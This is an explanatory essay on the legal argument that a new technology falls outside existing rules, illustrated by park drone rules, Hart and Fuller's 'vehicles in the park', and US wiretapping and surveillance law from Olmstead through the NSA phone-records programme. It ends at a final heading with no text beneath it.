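# The argument that a new technology falls outside existing rules

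## What the argument claims and how legal rules come to have gaps

The novelty argument is the claim that an existing legal rule does not cover an activity because someone now does it with a new technology. Governments and companies have made it about telephone wiretaps, phone location data, ride-hailing apps, crypto-tokens and, more recently, AI chatbots. For example, in November 2025 the US military had been attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, gives a president 60 days of "hostilities" before Congress must approve, and the 60 days were running out. Roll Call (2025) reported that a senior official said the strikes were not hostilities because drones did most of the firing and no American was near enough to get hurt.

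### The argument in steps

A rule applies to X, and the new thing is not X, so the rule does not apply to it. In the case of the boats, X is "hostilities".

The argument usually relies on an unstated step, that if no rule applies to a technology, its use is allowed. This follows only where the law permits whatever it does not forbid, as it normally does for private people and companies. The default can also be the reverse. Under the policies that bind managers of US national parks, a new kind of park use may go ahead only after a superintendent has judged that it will not cause unacceptable harm. Showing that a device is unlike anything in the existing rules therefore counts against allowing it there.

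Most disputes are about whether the new thing is X. How X got into the rule helps explain why people can disagree about this in good faith.

### Proxies

Lawmakers usually write a rule to prevent some harm. Harms are often hard to see and harder to prove, so lawmakers base the rule on a proxy, a fact that a police officer or clerk can check on the spot.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a statute that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in any railway station. It is clearly aimed at people who use the benches as beds and leave tired passengers standing. The police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger whose train was late, and who was asleep sitting upright at three in the morning. The other had settled in for the night with a blanket and a pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Under the statute's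 wording, the passenger is guilty and the man with the pillow is not. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases it was not aimed at, like the passenger's, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was aimed at, like that of the man with the pillow.

The station example involved no new technology. Nearly every proxy is a slightly imperfect match for the harm it stands for from the start. People tolerate the mismatches while they are rare, but a new technology can make them common.

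This happened to the rules for US national parks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bans "operating or using aircraft" in parks outside designated places, and the parks' definition of "aircraft" covered only devices for human flight. When nearly everything that flew under power carried a person, that definition covered most of the flights that caused noise and danger or frightened animals. Then small drones became cheap. In April 2014, volunteers at Zion National Park watched one scatter a herd of bighorn sheep and separate several young from the adults. The same month, another flew loudly back and forth over the Grand Canyon, near 40 visitors gathered for the sunset, and crashed into it. The National Park Service's *Unmanned Aircraft* (2014), a memorandum to park managers, conceded that the aircraft ban did not apply to these drones, which caused the same kinds of harm but carried no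 one.

A rule's wording can also cover a case that falls outside its purpose. The park regulations forbid running a portable motor in undeveloped areas without a permit, and that includes an electric motor that hardly anyone can hear.

### A scooter and a drone in the park

The standard example in legal theory is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park, which the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that human invention keeps producing more of these cases. Logic cannot settle them, he argued, because a toy car does not come already classified as a vehicle for the purpose of the rule.

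Suppose the two arrivals are an electric scooter and a delivery drone, and we go only by the wording of the rule. In everyday speech, the scooter may or may not count as a vehicle. Lawyers sometimes have a legal definition to use instead, and Josh Blackman (2010), in *The "No Vehicles in the Park" riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, jokingly offered the one that Congress uses for federal statutes: any "artificial contrivance" that can serve as transport on land. That definition covers the scooter but also, as Blackman noted, wheelchairs and baby carriages. It excludes the drone, which does not travel on land.

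A real case supports the same conclusion about the drone. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had moved a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and prosecutors charged him under a law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. The law listed cars, trucks and motorcycles and then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but the justices threw out the conviction. They reasoned that "vehicle" in ordinary speech brings to mind something that moves on land, and that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime. They declined to stretch the statute "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies". Airplanes were no longer new when Congress passed the law in 1919, but nobody had mentioned them in the debates.

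Fuller thought this way of reading a rule was backwards. He argued that we know a car is forbidden only because we can guess what the rule is for, and a noisy car defeats any likely purpose, whether that is quiet or the safety of people out for a stroll. His counterexample was a military truck in working order that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep it out.

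If Hart's rule is read for its purpose, the drone now looks like the clearer violation, because it is noisy and could drop a parcel on somebody. The answer for the scooter depends on which purpose the reader picks. An electric scooter can stay if the aim is quiet, but it probably has to go, or at least slow down, if the aim is to protect walkers. The weakness of Fuller's method is that Hart's rule has no stated purpose, so the reader has to supply one.

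The managers of the National Mall in Washington have had to answer the question in practice. The National Park Service's *National Mall and Memorial Parks Superintendent's Compendium* (2026) allows scooters on set routes at up to 8 miles per hour and bans drones from taking off or landing without written approval. A reader who cared about both safety and quiet would reach similar rules.

The scooter and the drone are hard for different reasons, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) distinguishes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. With the scooter, the word "vehicle" is unclear. Schauer borrows the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of "open texture", that even a precise word can turn vague when something unforeseen appears. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. In other cases, Schauer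 writes, "our language does not fail us but our law does". The drone is one of these, because the word is clear enough but gives what may be a bad result.

Schauer argues that a legal system may sensibly accept some bad results from following a rule's wording over its purpose, because this keeps judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules to suit their own, perhaps mistaken, idea of the best outcome. Relying on purpose also calls for care because it can narrow a rule as easily as extend it. The official who defended the boat strikes argued from purpose, claiming that the War Powers Resolution exists to keep American service members out of harm's way and that a drone puts none of them there.

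### Precise rules, open standards and named techniques

Some of this trouble depends on how lawmakers write the law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, in the narrow sense, before people act, as with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, they leave a court or an official to decide the content afterwards. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against "unreasonable" searches by government, is a standard.

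A separate choice is whether to name the technology. A technology-neutral rule describes an act or an effect and leaves out the technique. A technology-specific rule depends on a named technique or technical measure for its reach. People tend to run the two choices together, as if every precise rule had to name a machine. The National Mall's rulebook has all four combinations:

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
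|---|---|---|
| **Technology-neutral** | Temporary structures may be no taller than 45 feet | No unreasonably loud noise at night that is likely to disturb people at home |
| **Technology-specific** | Segways and scooters may go no faster than 8 miles per hour | Riders of Segways and scooters must take reasonable care |

The novelty argument is strongest where a rule is precise and names the machine it covers. The history of the Segway, the two-wheeled upright scooter, shows how such rules come about. According to Bryant Walker Smith's *Micromobility Vehicles in the Park*, the company lobbied US states hard for its own legal category and got definitions that sounded general but in effect described only Segways. When electric scooters arrived later, many of the states that regulated them had to write new definitions. Others applied the definitions they already had. South Carolina regulators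 at one point concluded informally that an electric scooter was a motor vehicle that had to be registered but could not be, so nobody could legally ride one on a public road.

Neutral wording adapts better to new technology. The same section of the park regulations that bans "aircraft" also bans delivering or picking up a person or object by "parachute, helicopter, or other airborne means". In 2014 the Park Service thought that "other airborne means" might cover a delivery drone, while the aircraft ban two paragraphs above could not. Its memorandum also listed rules against harassing wildlife and making unreasonable noise, which apply whatever machine is used. But these rules apply only after the harm is done, so they could not keep drones out of the parks in advance.

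Open standards leave even fewer gaps, since a court can apply "reasonable" to anything, but they don't give the fair warning that mattered so much in *McBoyle*. Schauer notes that a Montana statute from 1995 required drivers only to go at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, without setting a numerical limit. The state's highest court struck it down in 1998.

New, specific rules still rely on proxies. The drone ban that parks adopted in 2014 covers launching, landing or operating a drone "from or on" park land, so its wording doesn't cover a pilot who stands outside the park and flies a drone over it, however loud the drone is.

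### The familiarity argument

Instead of arguing that a new technology is too unfamiliar for an old rule to apply, people can argue that it is nothing new, so an old permission covers it. In this familiarity argument, the law allows Y and the new technology is just Y by other means, so the law allows the new technology.

Both arguments can remove a safeguard, meaning a legal rule that limits what a government or company may do to people, such as a warrant, a disclosure duty or a time limit on war. They can also be used together. Before 2014, some parks let hobbyists fly model airplanes at agreed spots. Someone flying a camera drone at one of those spots could argue that the aircraft ban didn't apply because nobody rides in a drone, and that they needed no permit because a drone is a model airplane, which the park already allowed. These claims are consistent, and together they would let the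 drone fly. The 2014 memorandum dealt with both by putting model airplanes, quadcopters and drones into a single category and exempting only the model flying that a park had already authorized in writing.

Permissions also rest on proxies. Whoever allowed model airplanes presumably pictured a few enthusiasts on a field. The flying was harmless because there were few flyers and the planes had a short range, but the permission was written for model airplanes without either limit.

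People argued over the early Internet in the same terms. Tim Wu (1999), in *Application-Centered Internet Analysis*, describes one camp that thought the Internet was so new that it needed its own law and another that saw the usual legal problems in a new medium. He calls the debate "a battle of analogies" between cyberspace as a place and the Internet as a telephone. Wu objected that each camp treated one use of the Internet as the whole of it. Buying a train ticket online is still buying a train ticket, and it would be ludicrous to apply a special cyberlaw to it. Junk email is different because, unlike a web page, it arrives uninvited. On this view, asking whether the technology is new is too coarse, and one has to ask about a particular use.

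The train ticket also shows that treating a new case like an old one can keep a safeguard in place. "This is an ordinary sale, so the ordinary rules for sales apply" is a reply to the novelty argument. It is a familiarity argument, in the sense used here, only if the old rule is a permission.

### Who decides

Hart wrote that when a case falls in the penumbra of a rule, where it is unclear whether the rule applies, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and it matters a good deal who decides.

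People think first of courts as the deciders, but a court has to wait for a dispute, which may take years to arise. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on the stolen airplane, a trial court had sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and an appeals court had upheld the sentence.

Regulators can move sooner. Within four months of the incident with the sheep, the Park Service had ordered every national park to close its land to drones. It could do this because its regulations already let superintendents close areas or limit uses, provided they gave written reasons and explained why a milder measure would not work. A regulator without a similar power has to work with the existing wording of its rules.

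A legislature can change a rule's wording to include or exclude a new technology. The *McBoyle* opinion mentions that Congress extended "vehicle" to cover air travel in a 1922 tariff law and expressly excluded aircraft in a 1930 one. The maker of the technology may be involved in such changes, as the Segway definitions show.

Often, though, the first answer comes from lawyers who work for the body that wants to act. A company about to launch a product relies on its own lawyers until somebody sues or a regulator steps in. Governments also rely on their own lawyers. Euronews (2025) attributed the administration's view that the boat strikes were not hostilities to Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Defense One (2025) reported that a legal official told lawmakers the administration would not ask for more time or for their approval. The strikes could continue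 without anyone outside the executive branch agreeing to that reading of "hostilities".

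## Telephone wiretapping in the United States, 1928 to 1968

In 1928 the Supreme Court held that federal agents who tapped telephone lines from outside a house had not conducted a "search", so the Fourth Amendment did not apply. The Court abandoned that reading in 1967.

### Why a search meant going in

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". It requires a warrant to be based on probable cause, roughly good grounds for suspicion, and to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. In practice, officers usually need a judge's permission to search someone's home.

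The Fourth Amendment was a response to particular abuses. Attorney General Edward Levi described them in a 1975 statement to a Senate committee, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities*. Customs officers in the American colonies carried writs of assistance, open-ended papers that let them ransack the house of anyone they suspected of holding smuggled goods. In England, messengers with a general warrant seized the papers of John Entick, who had criticised the Crown. Entick sued them for trespass and won in 1765.

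In 1765 hardly anyone could read the papers in a man's drawer or follow a quiet conversation in his study without entering the house. Trespass was a natural thing to sue for when privacy was invaded, because entry nearly always accompanied the harm and a court could easily check it. Lord Camden, the judge in Entick's case, accepted that merely looking was not an offence, because the eye "cannot by the law of England be guilty of a trespass".

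Before the telephone cases, American judges had already extended the Fourth Amendment slightly beyond forced entry into a home. They required a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, though the letter had left the sender's house. They also found a violation when an army private pretended to pay a friendly call on a suspect and took papers from his office.

### Olmstead's telephones

The U.S. Supreme Court considered wiretapping in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Olmstead ran a bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition, when federal law banned the sale of alcohol. The business had at least 50 employees and two seagoing ships, and sold about $2 million of liquor a year. Customers ordered by telephone. Federal agents tapped the lines for nearly five months without a warrant, splicing small wires into them in the basement of the large building that housed Olmstead's main office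 and in the streets near the suspects' homes. They never trespassed on the suspects' property. Their notes filled 775 typewritten pages.

The government did not defend the agents' methods, which were a crime under Washington state law. It conceded that if wiretapping was a search, this search was unreasonable and the evidence inadmissible. The case therefore depended on whether the agents' wiretapping was a search, and the justices ruled five to four that it was not.

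Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, read "persons, houses, papers, and effects" as a list of material things. The agents had not entered the defendants' property or taken anything, and had used "the sense of hearing and that only". Taft wrote that someone who installs a telephone means to send his voice to people outside, and that the wires beyond his house are no more part of it than the highways they run along. He treated sealed letters differently because a letter is a paper, and because the government monopolises the mail and promises to protect it.

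Taft uses both arguments described in the previous section. He argues that the telephone is too new for the amendment's words to cover, and that listening is an old practice the law has never treated as a search.

Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out in his dissent that the Court had repeatedly let Congress use its old powers over things "of which the fathers could not have dreamed", such as the telegraph. He argued that the clauses protecting individuals must be able to adapt too. Otherwise, each invention would expand what the government may do without expanding the limits on it.

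Brandeis also argued that the real harm was the invasion of a person's security and liberty. He relied on an 1886 ruling that had treated the breaking of doors and rummaging of drawers as mere aggravations of that offence. The amendment addressed force because force was the only way to get at private papers when it was written. In his view, a tap exposed more than an opened letter did, because it picked up both sides of every call, including calls from anyone who happened to ring. He concluded that the amendment covers every unjustifiable intrusion on privacy, "whatever the means employed". He expected that the government would one day be able to reproduce papers in court without taking them out of the drawer.

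Pierce Butler, also dissenting, thought wiretapping was a search in the ordinary meaning of the word, since agents who listen for evidence are literally searching for it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who would write the *McBoyle* opinion about the stolen airplane three years later, was not sure that the amendment covered wiretaps. He would have thrown out the evidence because the agents had committed a crime to get it. Harlan Fiske Stone, who had banned wiretapping at the Justice Department as attorney general in 1924, agreed with Brandeis, Butler and Holmes on the main points.

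### The case for Taft

Taft's reading of the text is strong. Levi, who preferred where the law ended up, agreed that the amendment's wording "suggests a concern with tangible property". The warrant clause also fits conversation badly, because a warrant must describe the things to be seized and a future conversation is hard to describe. Brandeis's rule, by contrast, leaves judges to decide which intrusions are unjustifiable with little guidance from the text.

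Taft wrote that Congress could protect telephone calls by making intercepted ones inadmissible, but that courts should not do it by giving the Fourth Amendment "an enlarged and unusual meaning". He did not claim that wiretapping was a good idea. His suggestion was realistic. Brandeis listed 26 states that had made it a crime to intercept messages, and Congress had banned wiretapping in 1918 for as long as the government ran the telephone system. A legislature can also decide who may approve a tap and for which crimes, which a court can't easily do when ruling on one bootlegger's trial.

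After *Olmstead*, protection from wiretapping depended on Congress passing a law and the executive branch reading it fairly. This was a weakness because a constitutional safeguard is supposed to hold even when lawmakers would rather not limit the government. The telephone companies had warned in their brief in the case that making wiretapping a crime "will not suffice" if courts kept accepting the evidence.

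### What "intercept and divulge" meant

For several years, bills to ban wiretapping failed. In 1933 Congress barred wiretap evidence, but only in Prohibition cases. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 then provided that no person, unless authorised by the sender, "shall intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents "to any person".

Congress gave little thought to wiretapping when it passed the Communications Act of 1934, whose main purpose was to hand the regulation of wire and radio to a new commission. The government later used tapped calls to prosecute a group of alcohol smugglers, 72 of them according to Time's *Boards & Bureaus*, and argued that Congress could not have meant to hamper federal detectives. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the act's phrase "no person" includes federal agents and that testifying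 in court about a call counts as divulging it. This time the literal reading protected the people on the line, and the government appealed to the law's purpose. The two dissenters complained of "an overflow of sentimentality" that would help kidnappers and murderers.

The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later, and in *Nardone v. United States* (1939) the Court extended the ban to evidence that agents had found by following up on what they heard.

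The Justice Department did not take these rulings as an order to stop wiretapping. Because section 605 used the word "and", its lawyers argued that the section banned only intercepting and divulging together, and that sharing information within the federal government was not divulging it. The fullest account of what the department did is *Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance* (1976), by the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies.

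Attorney General Robert Jackson banned all FBI wiretapping in March 1940, but the ban lasted only about two months. On May 21 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to him that the Supreme Court could not have meant its ruling to apply to "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". Roosevelt authorised listening devices against people suspected of subversive activities, including spies, and asked Jackson to keep them to a minimum and to limit them to aliens as far as possible. By March 1941 Jackson had told a congressman that anyone could tap a telephone "with no risk of penalty" and act on what they heard, provided they did not divulge it.

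The department's reading of section 605 is grammatically defensible, although the first *Nardone* opinion implied that the section also banned interception by itself. Francis Biddle, Jackson's successor, said he would keep to that reading until the courts decided otherwise. The courts were unlikely to rule on it, because the department kept these taps out of trials and people who did not know that agents were listening could hardly sue.

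The limits in Roosevelt's memorandum did not last either. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Harry Truman to renew it, but quoted it without the sentence about keeping taps to a minimum and limiting them to aliens. He also asked for authority to tap in cases "vitally affecting the domestic security". Truman signed. An aide noticed the omission in 1950 and recommended that Truman consider withdrawing the order. Officials drafted a correction but never issued it.

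Congress had another chance to legislate on wiretapping, as Taft had suggested, in 1954, when the Justice Department asked for a law allowing national security taps without a warrant and making the evidence admissible. The House voted to require a warrant, the department withheld its support, and the bill died in the Senate, but the wiretapping continued.

### How many taps, and on whom

Levi gave the senators the FBI's yearly totals. These are some of them:

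| Year | Telephone wiretaps | Hidden microphones |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6 | 6 |
| 1945 | 519 | 186 |
| 1950 | 270 | 61 |
| 1955 | 214 | 102 |
| 1960 | 115 | 74 |
| 1965 | 233 | 67 |
| 1967 | 113 | 0 |

The totals are rough. A tap that ran over New Year counts in both years, and one that agents removed and later reinstated counts twice. The totals also exclude taps by other federal agencies and the state police.

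In their 2013 law review article *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance*, Hosein and Palow write that Congress answered *Olmstead* with "strict controls". The controls were strict in federal trials, where a defendant could now keep tapped calls out of evidence, but 519 wiretaps in 1945 suggest that they were not strict outside the courtroom.

The people the government wiretapped but never prosecuted lost the most. No judge reviewed the taps beforehand, and nobody told the targets afterwards. Until 1965 the attorney general did not have to renew approvals, so some taps ran for years. The labour leader Harry Bridges found out in 1941 that he was under surveillance, but most targets had no way of knowing. The Church Committee found that the government had listened, under labels such as "subversive activities" and "national security", to many people who had committed no crime and posed no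 real threat. Some politically useful information from the taps reached senior officials. The committee also credited wiretaps with valuable leads against foreign spies, so many of the taps would presumably have continued under a warrant requirement.

*Olmstead* was only partly to blame for this. In 1952 the attorney general refused to approve microphones that agents could plant only by trespassing, because planting them that way fell under the Fourth Amendment even on Taft's reading. Two years later a new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, cited no legal authority when he allowed them where the national interest required it, even in bedrooms if necessary.

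### A few inches of wall

Meanwhile, the entry test produced odd results. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents investigating a bankruptcy fraud slipped into a lawyer's office at night and hid a listening device in the wall, but it didn't work. The next day, they listened to the conversations from the room next door by holding a sensitive receiver called a detectaphone against the wall.

The defendants argued that a man talking in his own office, unlike a man on the telephone, is not sending his voice anywhere. The U.S. Supreme Court called this distinction "too nice for practical application" and refused to overrule *Olmstead*. It also held that section 605 did not cover what the agents heard the lawyer say into his telephone, because the agents picked up his voice in the room and not on the wire. Three of the eight participating justices thought *Olmstead* was wrong. One of them,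 Frank Murphy, wrote that a search "no longer requires physical entry".

In 1961 the Court ruled the other way on a "spike mike" that officers had driven into a shared wall until it touched the neighbour's heating duct. The difference of a few inches between the two cases could hardly have mattered to the people inside. A test based on physical entry now missed many serious invasions of privacy.

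### Katz and the 1968 act

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the entry test in *Katz v. United States* in 1967. FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth from which Katz was passing on betting information. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the agents had not physically entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment protects people and not places, so its protection cannot depend on physical intrusion into a particular space. Later courts adopted Justice John Marshall Harlan's test, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to recognise the expectation as reasonable.

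This closed the gap but made the law less clear, because the new test is an open standard. Levi pointed out that the test is also partly circular. *Olmstead* and *Goldman* had both allowed this kind of listening, so it is hard to see how Katz could reasonably have expected privacy in 1967. Levi thought the justices had really made a value judgement that unlimited listening would do too much damage to the way people think and talk. This is close to Brandeis's argument, and it leaves judges with the same wide discretion.

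*Katz* also gave Congress some guidance. According to *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997), a law journal article, the justices condemned long, continuous and indiscriminate eavesdropping in *Berger v. New York*, a few months before *Katz*, and indicated in *Katz* that a short, narrowly aimed tap would be acceptable if a judge approved it first. Congress wrote detailed rules along these lines in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968.

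Much of Title III replaces protections that an ordinary search provides automatically. Officers who search a house normally announce themselves, so the occupant can see what they do and complain to a judge. They leave when they have finished, and need a new warrant to come back. A wiretap runs day and night, picks up every caller, and works only if the target doesn't know about it. So under Title III a judge must find probable cause, the crime must be on a list, and other methods of investigation must be inadequate. Agents must try not to record innocent conversations. The court must ensure that the people named in the order are notified, normally within 90 days of the end of the tap, and a defendant can challenge the evidence before trial. Title III made other wiretapping a crime. The list of crimes that can justify a wiretap grew from 26 in 1968 to 95 by 1996, when it included false statements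 on loan applications.

The act left two large gaps. It expressly did not limit the president's constitutional power to protect national security, and the Justice Department went on tapping telephones without warrants in such cases. The Court barred this for purely domestic groups in 1972, and Congress regulated foreign intelligence taps in 1978. Title III also covered only the human voice, whether face to face or over a wire, so Congress had to amend it in 1986 to bring in e-mail.

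## Email, phone records and location data, 1986 to 2026

After *Katz*, federal agents generally needed a warrant to listen to a telephone call. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the records that telephone companies and banks keep about their customers. Over the next forty years companies came to hold far more, including people's email and records of where they had been. Government lawyers argued that the 1970s rulings covered most of this information.

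### What people hand to companies

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating untaxed whiskey had used subpoenas, which are demands for documents that need no finding of probable cause, to obtain a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The justices held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on.

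*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) began with a robbery in Baltimore, after which the victim started getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. The police suspected Michael Smith and, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to connect his line at its offices to a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled. The device soon recorded a call to the victim's house. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that using it was not a search, because Smith had given the numbers to the telephone company by dialling them.

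The two cases established the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The doctrine treats telling a company something as a sign that a person no longer minds who knows it. That sign was unreliable from the start. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in *Smith* that it is pointless to speak of people accepting a risk when they have no realistic alternative, and hardly anyone could do without a telephone.

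In 1979, though, practical limits kept the damage small. The pen register covered one line, belonging to a man the police already suspected, and it could not pick up voices or show whether anyone had answered. The justices mentioned these limits, but later lawyers could quote the rule without them.

### The 180-day rule

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 was partly a response to the third-party doctrine, which suggests that the Constitution might not protect your email at all if a company holds it. Congress therefore wrote protections into a statute. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes how people at the time dialled up and downloaded their messages to a personal computer. Congress expected the law to last a decade, or maybe two, before it needed updating.

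The act also required a court order for pen registers, but a judge must grant it if a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation.

Under the act, the police needed a warrant to get the text of a message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, they could use a subpoena or a court order that required less than probable cause. With either one, they had to notify the customer, but they could delay the notice.

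This made sense in 1986, when storage was expensive and a provider's computer was mostly a relay that held messages until the customer fetched them. The customer had probably forgotten any message left there for six months, so age was an easily checked sign of abandonment. A House committee thought such a copy was closer to the provider's own business records than to a letter.

Storage then became almost free. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it offered each user a gigabyte and encouraged people to keep everything. A year-old email was now usually one that its owner had chosen to keep, but the act's rule had not changed, and the police could still get the email without a warrant. They would have needed a warrant to take the same message on paper from a desk drawer, however old it was.

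The Justice Department widened the gap by interpreting the act's definition of "electronic storage" to exclude messages the customer had already opened. Under that interpretation, an email could lose its warrant protection on the day it arrived if the customer opened it. A federal appeals court in California rejected the interpretation in 2004, but its ruling did not bind courts outside its circuit.

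In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati settled the constitutional question about email for at least part of the country. Agents investigating Steven Warshak, the owner of a diet-supplement and "male enhancement" company, for fraud asked his email provider in 2004 to start keeping copies of his messages. They then obtained about 27,000 of them with a subpoena and a court order, and Warshak did not learn of this for more than a year. The court held that people reasonably expect their email to stay private. The judges reasoned that an email provider does the job of a post office or a telephone company, and that the police cannot order a post office to hand over a sealed letter without a warrant. They struck down the 1986 act to the extent that it let the government obtain email without one.

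The judges compared the new technology with an old one to keep a safeguard in place. They still allowed the evidence against Warshak because the agents had relied in good faith on the statute.

*Warshak* was binding in only four states, but large email providers began asking for warrants everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat email older than 180 days differently. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant for email of any age, but the bill died in the Senate. The old rules are still in the statute. Brookings reports that members have introduced bills to update the act in every Congress for the past 15 years.

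### Dialled numbers in bulk

The government's most ambitious use of *Smith* was secret. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders. The NSA also began collecting telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Metadata includes details such as who contacted whom and when, but not the content of the communication.

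In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded they could not defend the bulk collection of internet metadata, and Bush suspended it. The department then looked for a statute that would allow the collection and went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978 to approve intelligence wiretaps. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

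In July 2004 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the statute letting intelligence agencies use pen registers covered the bulk collection. She reasoned that the "to", "from" and time of an email are the same sort of thing as a dialled number, in which nobody has a protected interest under *Smith*. Because no individual has such an interest, she concluded, the number of people whose data the government takes makes no difference under the Fourth Amendment.

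The first step was sound enough, since Congress had expressly extended the pen register laws to "routing" and "addressing" information in 2001, and that wording covered email. The last step, which inferred that people had no privacy interest in millions of combined records because they had none in each person's records, was weak. *Smith* concerned a device that could reveal little about one man over a few days. A year of everyone's contacts shows who is seeing a psychiatrist, organising a strike or having an affair, which no single record shows. The inference holds only if combining the records reveals nothing more about each person.

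### "Relevant" and "collect"

In 2006 the surveillance court approved the same approach for telephone records, under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. That section let the government obtain "any tangible things" if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. About every 90 days, the court issued new orders requiring telephone companies to hand over daily records of all their customers' calls, including local ones. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what anyone said.

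The government argued that all the phone records were "relevant" because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. Analysts could not know in advance which calls those were, and could find them only by searching all the records together. The government pointed out that courts had long let investigators subpoena large sets of documents to find a few useful ones. But those subpoenas were for the records of a particular business or period, in a particular investigation. On the government's reading, it is hard to think of any record that would not be relevant to something. In practice the NSA received much less than all US call records because it struggled to keep up with the growth of mobile calls. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the agency was getting under 30 percent of them.

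The surveillance court allowed analysts to look up a number in the database only if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group. In 2012 they looked up fewer than 300 numbers. They could then follow a number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step further. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated in 2014 that if everyone had 75 contacts, a single lookup would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

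The rest of the defence relied on the word "collect". Under a 1982 Defense Department regulation, an agency had "collected" electronic data only when it had "processed" it "into intelligible form". The government might therefore hold a copy of someone's phone records, which most people would call collecting them, without having "collected" them under the regulation.

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders for telephone records. Clapper said in a television interview that to him, collecting meant taking a book off the library shelf and opening it. He later apologised to the Senate committee for an erroneous answer and said that the telephone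 programme had not been on his mind, so the definition may not fully explain his answer. The Defense Department changed the definition in 2016, and information now counts as collected once an agency receives it.

The federal judge Richard Posner made a serious argument for this vocabulary in 2005, when he wrote that a computer "is not a sentient being" and so cannot invade anyone's privacy by sifting data. He thought that machine sifting also protects privacy, because people never see most of the material. If the harm of surveillance is that an official learns your secrets, a record that nobody looks at does very little harm.

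But the argument depends on the limits on looking at the records, and outsiders cannot check those limits. In 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the NSA had been automatically comparing each day's incoming call records with an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard of reasonable suspicion. The automated scanning itself had broken the court's rules for more than two years. Collection can also cause harm even if nobody reads the records, because people who know that the government keeps a record of their calls may decide not to call a journalist or a lawyer.

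### How the bulk programmes ended

The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk in 2011. After Snowden's leak, two federal trial judges ruled on the telephone programme within two weeks of each other in December 2013. Judge Richard Leon in Washington held that the programme was probably unconstitutional, reasoning that nobody in 1979 could have imagined it, so *Smith* was no guide. Judge William Pauley in New York held that *Smith* controlled the case regardless of how many records the government took.

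On appeal from Pauley's ruling, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges found the government's reading of "relevant" unprecedented and wrote that Congress would have said so plainly if it had wanted to allow such a large expansion of surveillance. They did not decide whether *Smith* covered bulk collection, so they did not reject the familiarity argument.

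In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215 and the pen register law. The telephone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request them using a "specific selection term", such as a phone number. The programme shrank but remained large. In 2017 the NSA received 534 million call records, counting duplicates, under orders covering about 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting three years of records because companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive. It later stopped using the programme, and Congress let the authority expire in 2020.

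### Carpenter and the log of a phone's movements

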